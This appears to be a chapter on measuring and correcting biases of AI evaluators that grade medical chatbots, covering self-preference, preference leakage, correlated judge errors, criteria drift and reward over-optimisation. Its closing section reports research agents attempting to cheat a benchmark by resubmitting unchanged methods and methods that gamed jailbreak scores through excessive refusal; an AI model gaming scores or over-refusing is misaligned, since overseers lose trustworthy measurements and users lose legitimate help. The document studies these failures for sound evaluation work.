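1. Collect replies to the same difficult prompts from the developer's own chatbot and from at least one unrelated chatbot.
2. Have physicians label all the replies without knowing who wrote them.
3. Keep the prompts on which the developer's chatbot and the unrelated one both gave an unsafe reply, and ask the physicians to mark pairs in which one danger is much harder to spot.
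4. Run the evaluator on both replies, without author labels, and compare its miss rates.
5. Repeat the comparison with an evaluator from another developer.

Suppose 100 prompts remain after step 3. The evaluator passes 24 of its own unsafe replies and 16 of the other chatbot's, so its self-preference ratio is 1.5. It passes both replies on 10 prompts, only its own on 14, and only the other chatbot's on 6. Twenty coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time, so the evidence of self-preference is weak. With 200 prompts and the same proportions, that probability drops below 2%.

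Repeating the test with another developer's evaluator helps show whether the original evaluator favours its own outputs or those outputs are harder to grade. If the other evaluator also passes 24 unsafe replies from the first chatbot and 16 from the second, the first chatbot's unsafe replies are probably harder to recognise, and both evaluators need a better rubric or more expert examples. If it passes 16 from each, the original evaluator is passing too many of its own unsafe outputs, and the developer should use the other evaluator to grade that chatbot.

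The developer should publish the miss rates themselves as well as the ratio. An evaluator that passes 3% of its own unsafe replies and 1% of another model's has a ratio of 3, but it would still be far safer than one that passes 40% of both.

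## When evaluator and generator share training data or ancestry

An evaluator from another company can still be closely related to the chatbot it grades. Suppose that, to avoid self-grading, a developer uses model A to grade a chatbot built on an unrelated base model, but has trained that chatbot on thousands of medical answers written by A. The chatbot's replies now resemble A's in phrasing, and perhaps also in how often they tell people to see a doctor "if symptoms persist". When A grades the heartburn reply, it is grading text close to what it would have written itself.

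In distillation, one model (the student) is trained on the outputs of another (the teacher). Two models can also be related because their developers used the same public collection of machine-written answers, or because they belong to the same family, such as GPT or Llama. Even unconnected companies train on much of the same web text and use similar methods. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* that such links can make models fail together even when they appear diverse.

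As with self-grading, a related evaluator may favour the chatbot's replies or share its blind spots.

### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models acting as judges (the teachers) favour models trained on their answers (the students). GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, separately on each teacher's answers, producing three students per base model. They started from versions without instruction training, because that training might already have included text from other models. The students answered 500 questions from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0, two benchmarks of general requests, and the teachers judged which of two students' answers was better.

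The preference leakage score compares how a student does before its own teacher and before the other student's teacher. If W(i, j) is the share of comparisons that student i wins when teacher j judges, the score for two students is

score = ½ × [(W(i, i) − Aᵢ) / Aᵢ + (W(j, j) − Aⱼ) / Aⱼ],

where Aᵢ is the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j), and Aⱼ is the same average for student j. Suppose each student wins 60% of comparisons before its own teacher and 40% before the other. Each averages 50%, and 60% is a fifth more than that, so the score is 20%. In one of the real comparisons, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% before GPT-4o and 36.8% before Gemini, and the score was 18.4%. When two students are about equally good, the score is therefore close to the number of percentage points by which a student's win rate changes with the judge.

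The table gives the average over both benchmarks.

| Teachers, who also judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage, but this doesn't prove that both judges are fair, because the score only compares them with each other. If they like the same style, each could favour both students over a third model's student, and the score would still be near zero.

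To find out which judges were biased, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 of the questions. Measured against their choices, Gemini favoured its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. The exact scores are less reliable than the general pattern, because rewording the judging prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%.

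### How close the relation has to be

Li and colleagues ran further tests with Mistral models trained on output from GPT-4o and Gemini. This pair has high leakage, so the figures in the next table may be higher than those for a typical pair.

| What links the judge to the student | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
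| A student of the judge wrote them, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series of the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the new student was not trained on the judge's text, yet the judge still favoured the student. A developer who trains a chatbot on answers from a small open model may therefore pass on the preferences of a larger model that taught the small one.

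For the "same series" test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For "another series", the judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. These older models are also weaker judges, and random mistakes push win rates towards 50%, so such mistakes may explain part of the drop to 2.8%.

The training method made a large difference too. The score was 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, 5.2% after preference optimisation, in which the teacher only picked the better of two answers, and −2.7% when the student saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt. So copying an evaluator's text seems riskier than training on its preferences. But the preference training used a single dataset, so we can't tell from it what happens when a chatbot trains against the same evaluator over many rounds.

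Mixing other data with the teacher's answers lowered the score roughly in proportion. Li and colleagues tried shares between 10% and 70% and found no level below which the leakage disappeared. Smaller students generally showed more leakage, perhaps because they learn the teacher's surface patterns more readily than its knowledge.

### What the evaluator responds to

The teacher models could hardly recognise their students' answers. Given a single answer, they were right about whether it came from their student 41% to 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. With pairs of answers, they were right 30% to 52% of the time. But BERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained as a classifier, identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The answers evidently carry traces of the teacher, and these can influence a judge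 that cannot identify the author.

Many of these traces are stylistic. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers and repeated the test with Gemini 2.0 instead of Gemini 1.5. For GPT and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed stylistic habits, to 9.8% when it removed formatting and to 11.2% when it changed the wording. For Llama and Gemini, removing stylistic habits lowered the score only from 18.8% to 14.6%. The remaining preference may come from the content or from traces that survived the rewriting.

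All these experiments measured general answer quality, so applying their results to safety grading is an inference. Leakage was lowest for mathematics and higher for writing and programming, and judging whether a warning is adequate is probably more like judging writing than mathematics. Ulurmak and Kurban also note that refusals may be formatted differently from other replies, which can distort safety scores. A student that copies its teacher's way of refusing could benefit from this. However, the judges compared pairs of answers, the format in which self-preference was also strongest, so yes/no safety criteria may produce less leakage.

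### Correcting the scores

Li and colleagues tried five remedies on pairs of answers that people had already compared, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. They measured the remaining bias as the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer minus the rate at which it wrongly rejected that model's answer. For example, suppose GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer in 30 of 100 pairs where people preferred the other model's, and wrongly rejected it in 12 of 100 pairs where people preferred it. The error bias would be 30 − 12, or 18 percentage points.

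| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the evaluator to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Having it reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all cases | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration uses human-labelled cases similar to the current one to estimate how much the evaluator favours the related model, and shifts its verdict by that amount. A medical evaluator could have one correction for drug doses and another for emergencies, each estimated from its own physician labels.

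The researchers call these results preliminary and describe the pairs inconsistently. In the main text, they write that one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna, and in the appendix they add that the other came from GPT-4 itself. If the appendix is right, the measure mixes preference leakage with self-preference. A safety team should therefore test contextual calibration on its own labels before relying on the method.

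### Favouring the family

An evaluator may also favour models from its own family that it didn't help train. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had evaluators from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers by models from those families. No evaluator judged its own answers.

The right way to test whether an evaluator favours its own model family is to compare its scores with other evaluators' scores for the same answers. By that measure, all four evaluators favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing one evaluator's scores across families can mislead because some families' answers are better than others. The Qwen evaluator awarded Qwen's answers 62% of the available points and the other families' answers 46% on average, a gap of 16 percentage points. But Qwen's answers were also the best, and the other three evaluators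 awarded them 54.4%, only 7.6 percentage points less than the Qwen evaluator did. The Yi evaluator seemed fair because it awarded Yi's answers 49.7% and the other families' answers 50.1%. But Yi's answers were weaker, and the other evaluators awarded them only 42.1%, also 7.6 percentage points less than Yi's own evaluator did.

The effect shrank by 61% when Awuni and colleagues controlled for how predictable each answer was to the evaluator, but it didn't shrink when they controlled for human preferences on a subset of the pairs. On average, an evaluator gave each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability it gave a token of another family's answer. This fits the idea that evaluators prefer familiar text, though the researchers treat it as an association, not proof of the cause.

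Other studies have found little or no family preference. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen evaluator favoured Qwen's texts 2.8 points less than the other evaluators did. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a GPT-5.4 evaluator gave GPT-5.4's descriptions 0.48 out of 1, while a Gemini evaluator gave them 0.58.

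*MHSafeEval* (2026) directly checks whether evaluators favour their own model family in safety verdicts. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both judged whether replies by eight AI counsellors were harmful. They agreed on 60% of verdicts about GPT-3.5 and 62% of those about Gemini 2.5, and the paper concludes that neither favoured its own family. This evidence is weak because, if each evaluator were lenient towards its own family, agreement would fall for both counsellors and the two rates could still be similar. It would have been more informative to report the share of each counsellor's replies that each evaluator judged harmful. Low agreement is a bigger worry here than favouritism, since the evaluators agreed on only 46% to 57% of verdicts about five other counsellors.

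### Strong models make similar mistakes

An evaluator with no preference for a chatbot's style can still share its errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a variant of Cohen's kappa to measure how similar two models' mistakes are. The measure corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach by chance. It counts two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, not just their final choices.

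The researchers then had nine evaluators mark free-text answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Evaluators gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for each model's true accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made mistakes more like one another's, even when they came from different developers. The study doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher marks.

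Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend on a larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even across companies and architectures.

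Kim and colleagues also showed how this affects grading by using one model's answers as the key for marking others. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever the evaluator had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the evaluator. Stronger models scored too low because some of their correct answers were marked wrong where the evaluator's own answer was wrong.

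### What a panel of five is worth

Developers often use several evaluators, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose five evaluators each miss 20% of unsafe replies, and a majority vote decides. If their mistakes are independent, the panel misses only about 6%, because at least three evaluators have to miss the same reply. But suppose 15% of the unsafe replies are late referrals that all five pass, and the evaluators' mistakes on the rest are independent. Each evaluator still misses 20% overall, but the panel now misses about 15%, so it uses five times the computation of a single evaluator to remove only a quarter of the misses.

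Statisticians summarise this with the effective number of evaluators,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of evaluators and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation among the unsafe replies in the example is about 0.71, so the five evaluators provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, as might happen with five versions of one model, the figure is 1.1. Adding more evaluators of the same kind can never raise it above 1/ρ.

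Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using 300 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences made for safety training.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 of 3 | 68.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 1.8 of 3 | 65.3% |
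| Five small open models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 of 5 | 69.0% |
| All of these | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 of 11 | 71.3% |

The three leading models come from different companies but had the most similar errors, and their majority vote did no better than the average of the three. Some of that similarity may come from faulty labels, since the human choice may be debatable when three strong models all disagree with it. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among the open models, but they acknowledge that systematic errors could distort it.

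Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and groups of five averaged 2.0. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The best single model was more accurate than the panel on two of three datasets, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Keeping only one model per family didn't help, because the most similar pairs came from different companies. Having the models reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

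More sophisticated ways of combining evaluators' votes bring small gains. The stable methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Kuai and colleagues gained 3.5 percentage points in accuracy over a majority vote by giving less weight to evaluators whose errors resembled those of the other evaluators or of the model being graded. A developer needs correctly labelled cases to set these weights.

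The effective number can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues reversed some labels to simulate a subgroup of evaluators failing together. The majority vote became less reliable, but the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A developer should therefore always report the panel's miss rate alongside the effective number.

### Checking whether an evaluator is independent

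A developer can combine these methods into one check:

1. Record the lineage of the evaluator and the chatbot: developer, base model, family, and any model that wrote or selected their training data. Include the models that wrote the rubric or the few-shot examples.
2. Choose at least one evaluator with no known link to the chatbot, and at least one chatbot with no known link to the main evaluator.
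3. Have every evaluator grade the replies of every chatbot, without author labels, on a set that physicians have labelled independently.
4. Compare the miss rates of different evaluators on the same chatbot, and subtract the difference in their general leniency.
5. List the unsafe replies that several evaluators passed, and calculate how strongly their errors correlate.

The first step can only raise suspicions, because companies seldom disclose their training data. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

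The next table shows an invented result of steps 3 and 4 for the chatbot that learned from model A's answers.

| Miss rate | Chatbot trained on A's answers | Unrelated chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 30% | 20% |
| Evaluator B | 16% | 14% |

Evaluator A misses 14 percentage points more of the related chatbot's unsafe replies than B does. But A is more lenient in general, since it also misses 6 points more of the unrelated chatbot's. That leaves 8 points that may come from the relationship. With 100 unsafe replies from each chatbot, the margin of error could be as large as 15 points, so the developer would need several hundred from each before drawing a conclusion. As in a test for self-preference, physicians should also check that one chatbot's unsafe replies aren't harder to spot than the other's.

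In step 5, shared misses on easy cases are the most revealing. Any two evaluators may overlook a rare drug interaction, but if both pass a reply that almost every other evaluator flags, they probably share a blind spot. Kuai and colleagues therefore give more weight to easy questions in their measure. For each question, they score whether both models failed and subtract the probability that both would fail independently at that difficulty. Across 18 models, pairs with higher scores were also more likely to endorse each other's wrong answers (a correlation of 0.51).

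If the check reveals a problem, a second evaluator from the same family is a poor remedy. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a Qwen evaluator was right 66.5% of the time when the prompt contained a misleading appeal to authority. Adding a second Qwen evaluator as reviewer raised this to 74.0%, but GPT-4o was the better reviewer for three of the four kinds of misleading cue tested. The best reviewer from another family depended on the kind of cue, so a developer should choose one by testing candidates on the errors that matter most.

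A weaker but different model can also be useful. On a general benchmark, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Giving the small models an equal vote still lowered accuracy on that benchmark, from 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies to 91.5% for the mixed panel. A developer can instead use the small model's objections to choose which replies a physician reads.

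Even with a panel, physicians need to read a random sample of the passed replies. If 500 of a chatbot's 10,000 replies are unsafe and the panel of five has the blind spot described above, all five evaluators pass about 75 late referrals, so disagreement between evaluators won't reveal them.

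## Keeping the evaluator stable as it and the model change

A miss rate from January applies to one evaluator, one chatbot and one group of physicians. By June, the developer may have edited the rubric and retrained the chatbot, the supplier of the evaluator's model may have replaced that model, and the physicians may have become stricter about late referrals. Any of these can change the share of flagged replies.

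The table separates five such changes. Most of the tests use replies that the developer has stored so that different evaluators and reviewers can grade the same text.

| What changes | How it shows | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| People's criteria | Reviewers reject replies they would once have accepted | Reviewers grade stored replies again without seeing their old labels |
| The rubric or few-shot examples | Verdicts on stored replies shift after an edit | The same model grades the stored replies with the old and the new prompt |
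| The evaluator's underlying model | Verdicts on stored replies shift although nobody edited the prompt | The old and the new model grade the stored replies with the same prompt |
| The kind of outputs | Verdicts on stored replies hold steady, but the flagged rate in production moves | The developer compares flagged rates within each topic and has people label new replies |
| A generator trained to please the evaluator | The score keeps improving after physicians stop seeing any improvement | Physicians label replies from successive stages of training |

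Verdicts also vary by chance. When Hisada and colleagues repeated a grading run, 7.3% of the verdicts changed. A developer should therefore run the old evaluator twice to see how much it disagrees with itself before attributing a difference to the new one. Chance alone should move about as many verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" as the other way, so if nearly all the changes are towards "safe", the new evaluator is probably more lenient.

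The stored replies should cover every kind of harm in the rubric, including those that an edit wasn't meant to affect. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that rubric edits can preserve an evaluator's agreement with people on a benchmark and still worsen its judgements of harmlessness elsewhere.

### Criteria drift

People's standards are hard to keep fixed because grading changes them. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this criteria drift. They observed it in nine developers trying out EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's outputs.

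The participants included software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants, and all had built products with language models. Their task was to check GPT-3.5 Turbo's work on 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model had to list up to three well-known people or things, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. Each participant had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud while working.

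EvalGen first has GPT-4 suggest criteria, which the user can edit. GPT-4 then writes several checks for each criterion, either as short programs or as prompts for a model that grades the outputs. Meanwhile, the user gives outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches these ratings. It then reports how many bad outputs the chosen checks catch and how many good ones they wrongly fail.

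Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model did. For example, two participants at first rejected any list containing an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often such items appeared, they wanted to accept lists made up mostly of proper nouns. One of the two also admitted giving some outputs a thumbs-down just to be consistent with earlier ratings.

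Participants also interpreted the same criterion differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted Nike left out altogether, and another wanted it listed without the hash symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol, so it matched only the second person's ratings. When asked whether the checks agreed with their ratings, the nine participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

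Criteria drift can reflect useful learning. A physician may not think to write a rule about late referrals until a chatbot recommends an antacid for chest pain, and adding that rule improves the rubric. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have learned something too, but they may also have lowered their standard to one the model could meet. To tell learning from lowered standards, a developer can ask reviewers to justify a new rule without mentioning how often the chatbot breaks it, since a dangerous reply isn't safe just because most chatbots make the same mistake.

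Changing the rule for what counts as unsafe, even for the better, makes old and new scores incomparable. Suppose physicians labelled 20 of 200 stored replies unsafe in January, and the evaluator caught 18 of them, a miss rate of 10%. In June, the physicians grade the same replies again and label those 20 and another 10 unsafe, all of them late referrals that the evaluator passed. It now misses 12 of 30, or 40%, although neither the evaluator nor the replies have changed. Comparing the two rates would suggest that the evaluator had broken, so the developer should publish both figures or recalculate January's with the new labels.

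Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people graded for longer, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw. They compare this to a court, which keeps getting cases that its earlier rulings don't cover. If they are right, each new chatbot version could change the criteria again. But the study had nine people working on an easy task for less than an hour, which is weak evidence that criteria never settle, and physicians applying a written policy might drift less.

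### A two-by-two test

A developer who replaces the evaluator and the chatbot in the same month can separate the effects of the two changes by having the old and new evaluators each grade the old and new chatbots' replies to the same prompts. The table shows the share of replies flagged in a made-up example.

| | Old chatbot's replies | New chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Old evaluator | 8% | 7% |
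| New evaluator | 5% | 4% |

When both the evaluator and the chatbot are replaced, the share of replies flagged falls from 8% to 4%, but 3 of those 4 percentage points come from the evaluator and only 1 from the chatbot. The new evaluator flags 3 points fewer than the old one on either chatbot's replies, and the new chatbot is flagged 1 point less than the old one by either evaluator. A dashboard that always shows the current evaluator's verdicts on the current chatbot would show only the combined drop.

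That one point could also be chance. With 1,000 replies from each chatbot, the difference between 8% and 7% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, which shrinks to about 0.7 with 10,000 replies from each. The 3-point difference between the evaluators is much easier to establish, because both grade the same replies.

If the developer changed both the evaluator's rubric and its underlying model, one more run can show how much each contributed to the 3-point fall due to the evaluator. Suppose the old model with the new rubric flags 4% of the old chatbot's replies. The new rubric accounts for a fall of 4 points, and the new model for a rise of 1. The developer should also try the new model with the old rubric, since a rubric can affect two models differently.

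None of these runs can show which evaluator is right. To find out, physicians can again label only the replies on which the two disagree. Suppose the old evaluator flagged 800 of 10,000 replies from the old chatbot, and the new one drops 400 of those flags and adds 100. Physicians read a random 100 of the 400 replies that lost their flags and find 20 unsafe, which implies about 80 among all 400. They read all 100 newly flagged replies and find 60 unsafe. The new evaluator thus catches about 20 fewer unsafe replies and raises about 280 fewer false alarms.

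Whether that is a good trade-off depends on which 80 replies the new evaluator misses. If many of them are emergencies, the developer should keep the old evaluator and accept the extra false alarms.

### When users ask different questions

The two-by-two test uses the same prompts for both chatbots, but in production the prompts also change. Suppose the evaluator flags 20% of replies about possible emergencies and 2% of all others. If emergencies rise from 10% of conversations one month to 30% the next, the overall flagged rate rises from 3.8% to 7.4% without any change in the chatbot or the evaluator. The developer can detect this by applying the current rate for each topic to the old mix of topics, which gives 3.8% again. The developer should report both figures, because users do face more unsafe replies in the second month.

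This adjustment fails if the evaluator's error rates change within a topic. A chatbot that starts accepting photographs of rashes, or serving patients in another country, produces replies unlike any the developer has stored. The evaluator may keep grading the old replies perfectly but misgrade a third of the new ones. The developer can discover this only by having physicians label a sample of the new replies. The developer then also has to use the new error rates when correcting the flagged rates.

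### Training a generator against the evaluator

An evaluator can also become less accurate because the developer uses its scores as a reward. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Machine learning researchers call the result over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to measure falls.

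Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people grade replies throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" judge instead. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 of the gold judge's comparisons between pairs of replies. They then optimised replies for the proxy's score and checked how the gold score changed.

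They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the generator writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the generator so that it earns higher proxy scores. The gold score R, which starts at zero, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of replies have moved from their starting values. The constant α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Both constants depend on the proxy.

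For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 0.8 for α and 0.2 for β, choosing the best of about six replies gives a gold score of 0.6. The score peaks at 0.8 with the best of about 147, and choosing from 22,000 lowers it to 0.6 again, the same as choosing from six. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula on up to 1,000 replies, then confirmed its predictions on up to 60,000.

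Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score that optimisation could reach. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so a few hundred physician labels may be too few to train a reward model. Penalising the generator for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

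These experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, and the gold judge was also a model, so the constants don't apply to a current safety evaluator. But the general pattern has appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences in place of people's, found the same curve in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

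It is less clear how much protection human data gives against over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore can't use the number of labels to calculate how long it is safe to train.

The practical alternative is to have physicians label a random sample of replies at several stages of training. The table shows what over-optimisation might look like.

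| Stage of training | Flagged by the evaluator | Unsafe according to physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8% | 7% |
| First checkpoint | 5% | 5% |
| Second checkpoint | 3% | 4% |
| Third checkpoint | 1% | 6% |

The evaluator scores the third checkpoint highest, but the developer should release the second, because by the third the chatbot may be ending every answer with a perfunctory line about seeing a doctor.

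If both evaluators had the same weakness, the two-by-two test would wrongly attribute the whole fall from 8% to 1% to the chatbot. The test works better when one of the evaluators played no part in training. If the rate falls by 7 points under the evaluator used as the reward but by only 1 point under an unrelated one, the chatbot has probably adapted to the first evaluator's errors. Preference leakage could produce a similar gap, so the developer should also check where the training data came from.

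### Models that reward themselves

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the reward model stayed fixed while the generator changed. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let both change together by using one model as generator and evaluator. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples whose grades ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

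The model then wrote four replies to each new prompt and graded each reply three times on a five-point scale. The replies with the highest and lowest average grades became a training pair, and training made the model more likely to write replies like the higher-graded one. The researchers did this twice, with 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second.

GPT-4 preferred the model's replies after the first round to its earlier replies in 55.5% of comparisons, and the earlier replies in 11.7%. After the second round, the newest model won 47.7% of comparisons with its predecessor and lost 12.5%. The model's grades also came to agree more closely with human rankings. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and the researchers expect the gains to level off eventually.

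This result differs from Africa and Ting's, probably because their models received the grade itself as the reward. Yuan and colleagues used grades only to rank four replies to the same prompt. Adding a point to all four grades leaves the ranking unchanged, so a model gains nothing from general leniency, though it can still learn from a bad ranking.

People had also written or ranked the starting data, Claude 2 helped choose when to stop training, and GPT-4 judged the results. Because of these outside checks, the study supports using a model's own grades as training data, but not as the final measure of success. It also tested general helpfulness rather than safety.

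Later work has tried to extend the method. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports gains from making the model's internal ways of scoring a reply more consistent. But consistency doesn't guarantee safety, since two internal scores can both be high for a reply that recommends an antacid for chest pain.

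*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a theory based on a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability the model already gives a reply. Each round of training tries to widen the gap between two replies' log-probabilities by the gap's current size. In the simplest case, where it does so exactly, each round squares the odds between them. Suppose a model gives a correct reply a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40%, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. The correct reply's probability rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

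If the antacid reply starts at 60% and the call for an ambulance at 40%, the same arithmetic would make the dangerous advice almost certain after three rounds. This suggests that self-grading helps when a model usually, but not always, gives the right answer, and does harm when its most likely answer is wrong. The comparison with Yuan and colleagues' method is only rough, because a written grade is a different signal from a log-probability.

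Self-refinement creates a similar loop without any training: the model criticises its own reply, rewrites it and grades the result, often several times. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) reported that self-bias grows in such loops. A simple model of selection that Gao and colleagues describe helps to explain why. If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution, then the share of a higher score that reflects better quality is on average

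variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

When the two variances are equal, a reply that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average, and one that scores 4 points above is only 2 points better. The gap between score and quality therefore grows as the model selects for higher scores. In self-refinement, the gap could grow faster because the errors aren't independent: the model misses the same flaws when it grades as when it writes. An outside evaluator that grades every draft can show whether the later ones are still improving.

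### Keeping the final grade out of the search

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had to prevent over-optimisation by AI agents that search for better training methods. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published the study in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

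The researchers used different tests for different purposes. For each problem, the agents optimised a combined score on three to five benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names and their own results but never saw the test questions. A separate program ran the tests and returned the scores. The combined score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

The agents never saw a further benchmark, because its data was stored under a user account they couldn't read. The researchers used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an untouched test of the methods they chose. They used Petri for that test. In Petri, one model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and a judge scores the conversation. The researchers didn't use the Petri scores to select anything. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models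 on almost every problem and length of conversation.

Optimising for a single benchmark worked badly. In a trial on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmark it was optimised for. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. In similar trials on jailbreaks, some methods raised the score mainly by making the model refuse more. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

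Even with several benchmarks, higher scores eventually stopped bringing safer behaviour. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different parts of the ranking for deception, scoring them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom of the ranking 8.1, one near the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top apparently brought no gain in the audit. The researchers tested only four methods for each of two problems, and say small models or slow but steady gains could also explain the pattern.

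A monitor caught 39 attempts by the agents to cheat among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A human team can unintentionally reward luck in the same way. If 20 equally safe chatbots each have a true unsafe rate of 7% and the developer tests each on 1,000 replies, the lowest measured rate will on average be about 5.5%. The developer should therefore test the best-scoring chatbot again on new replies.

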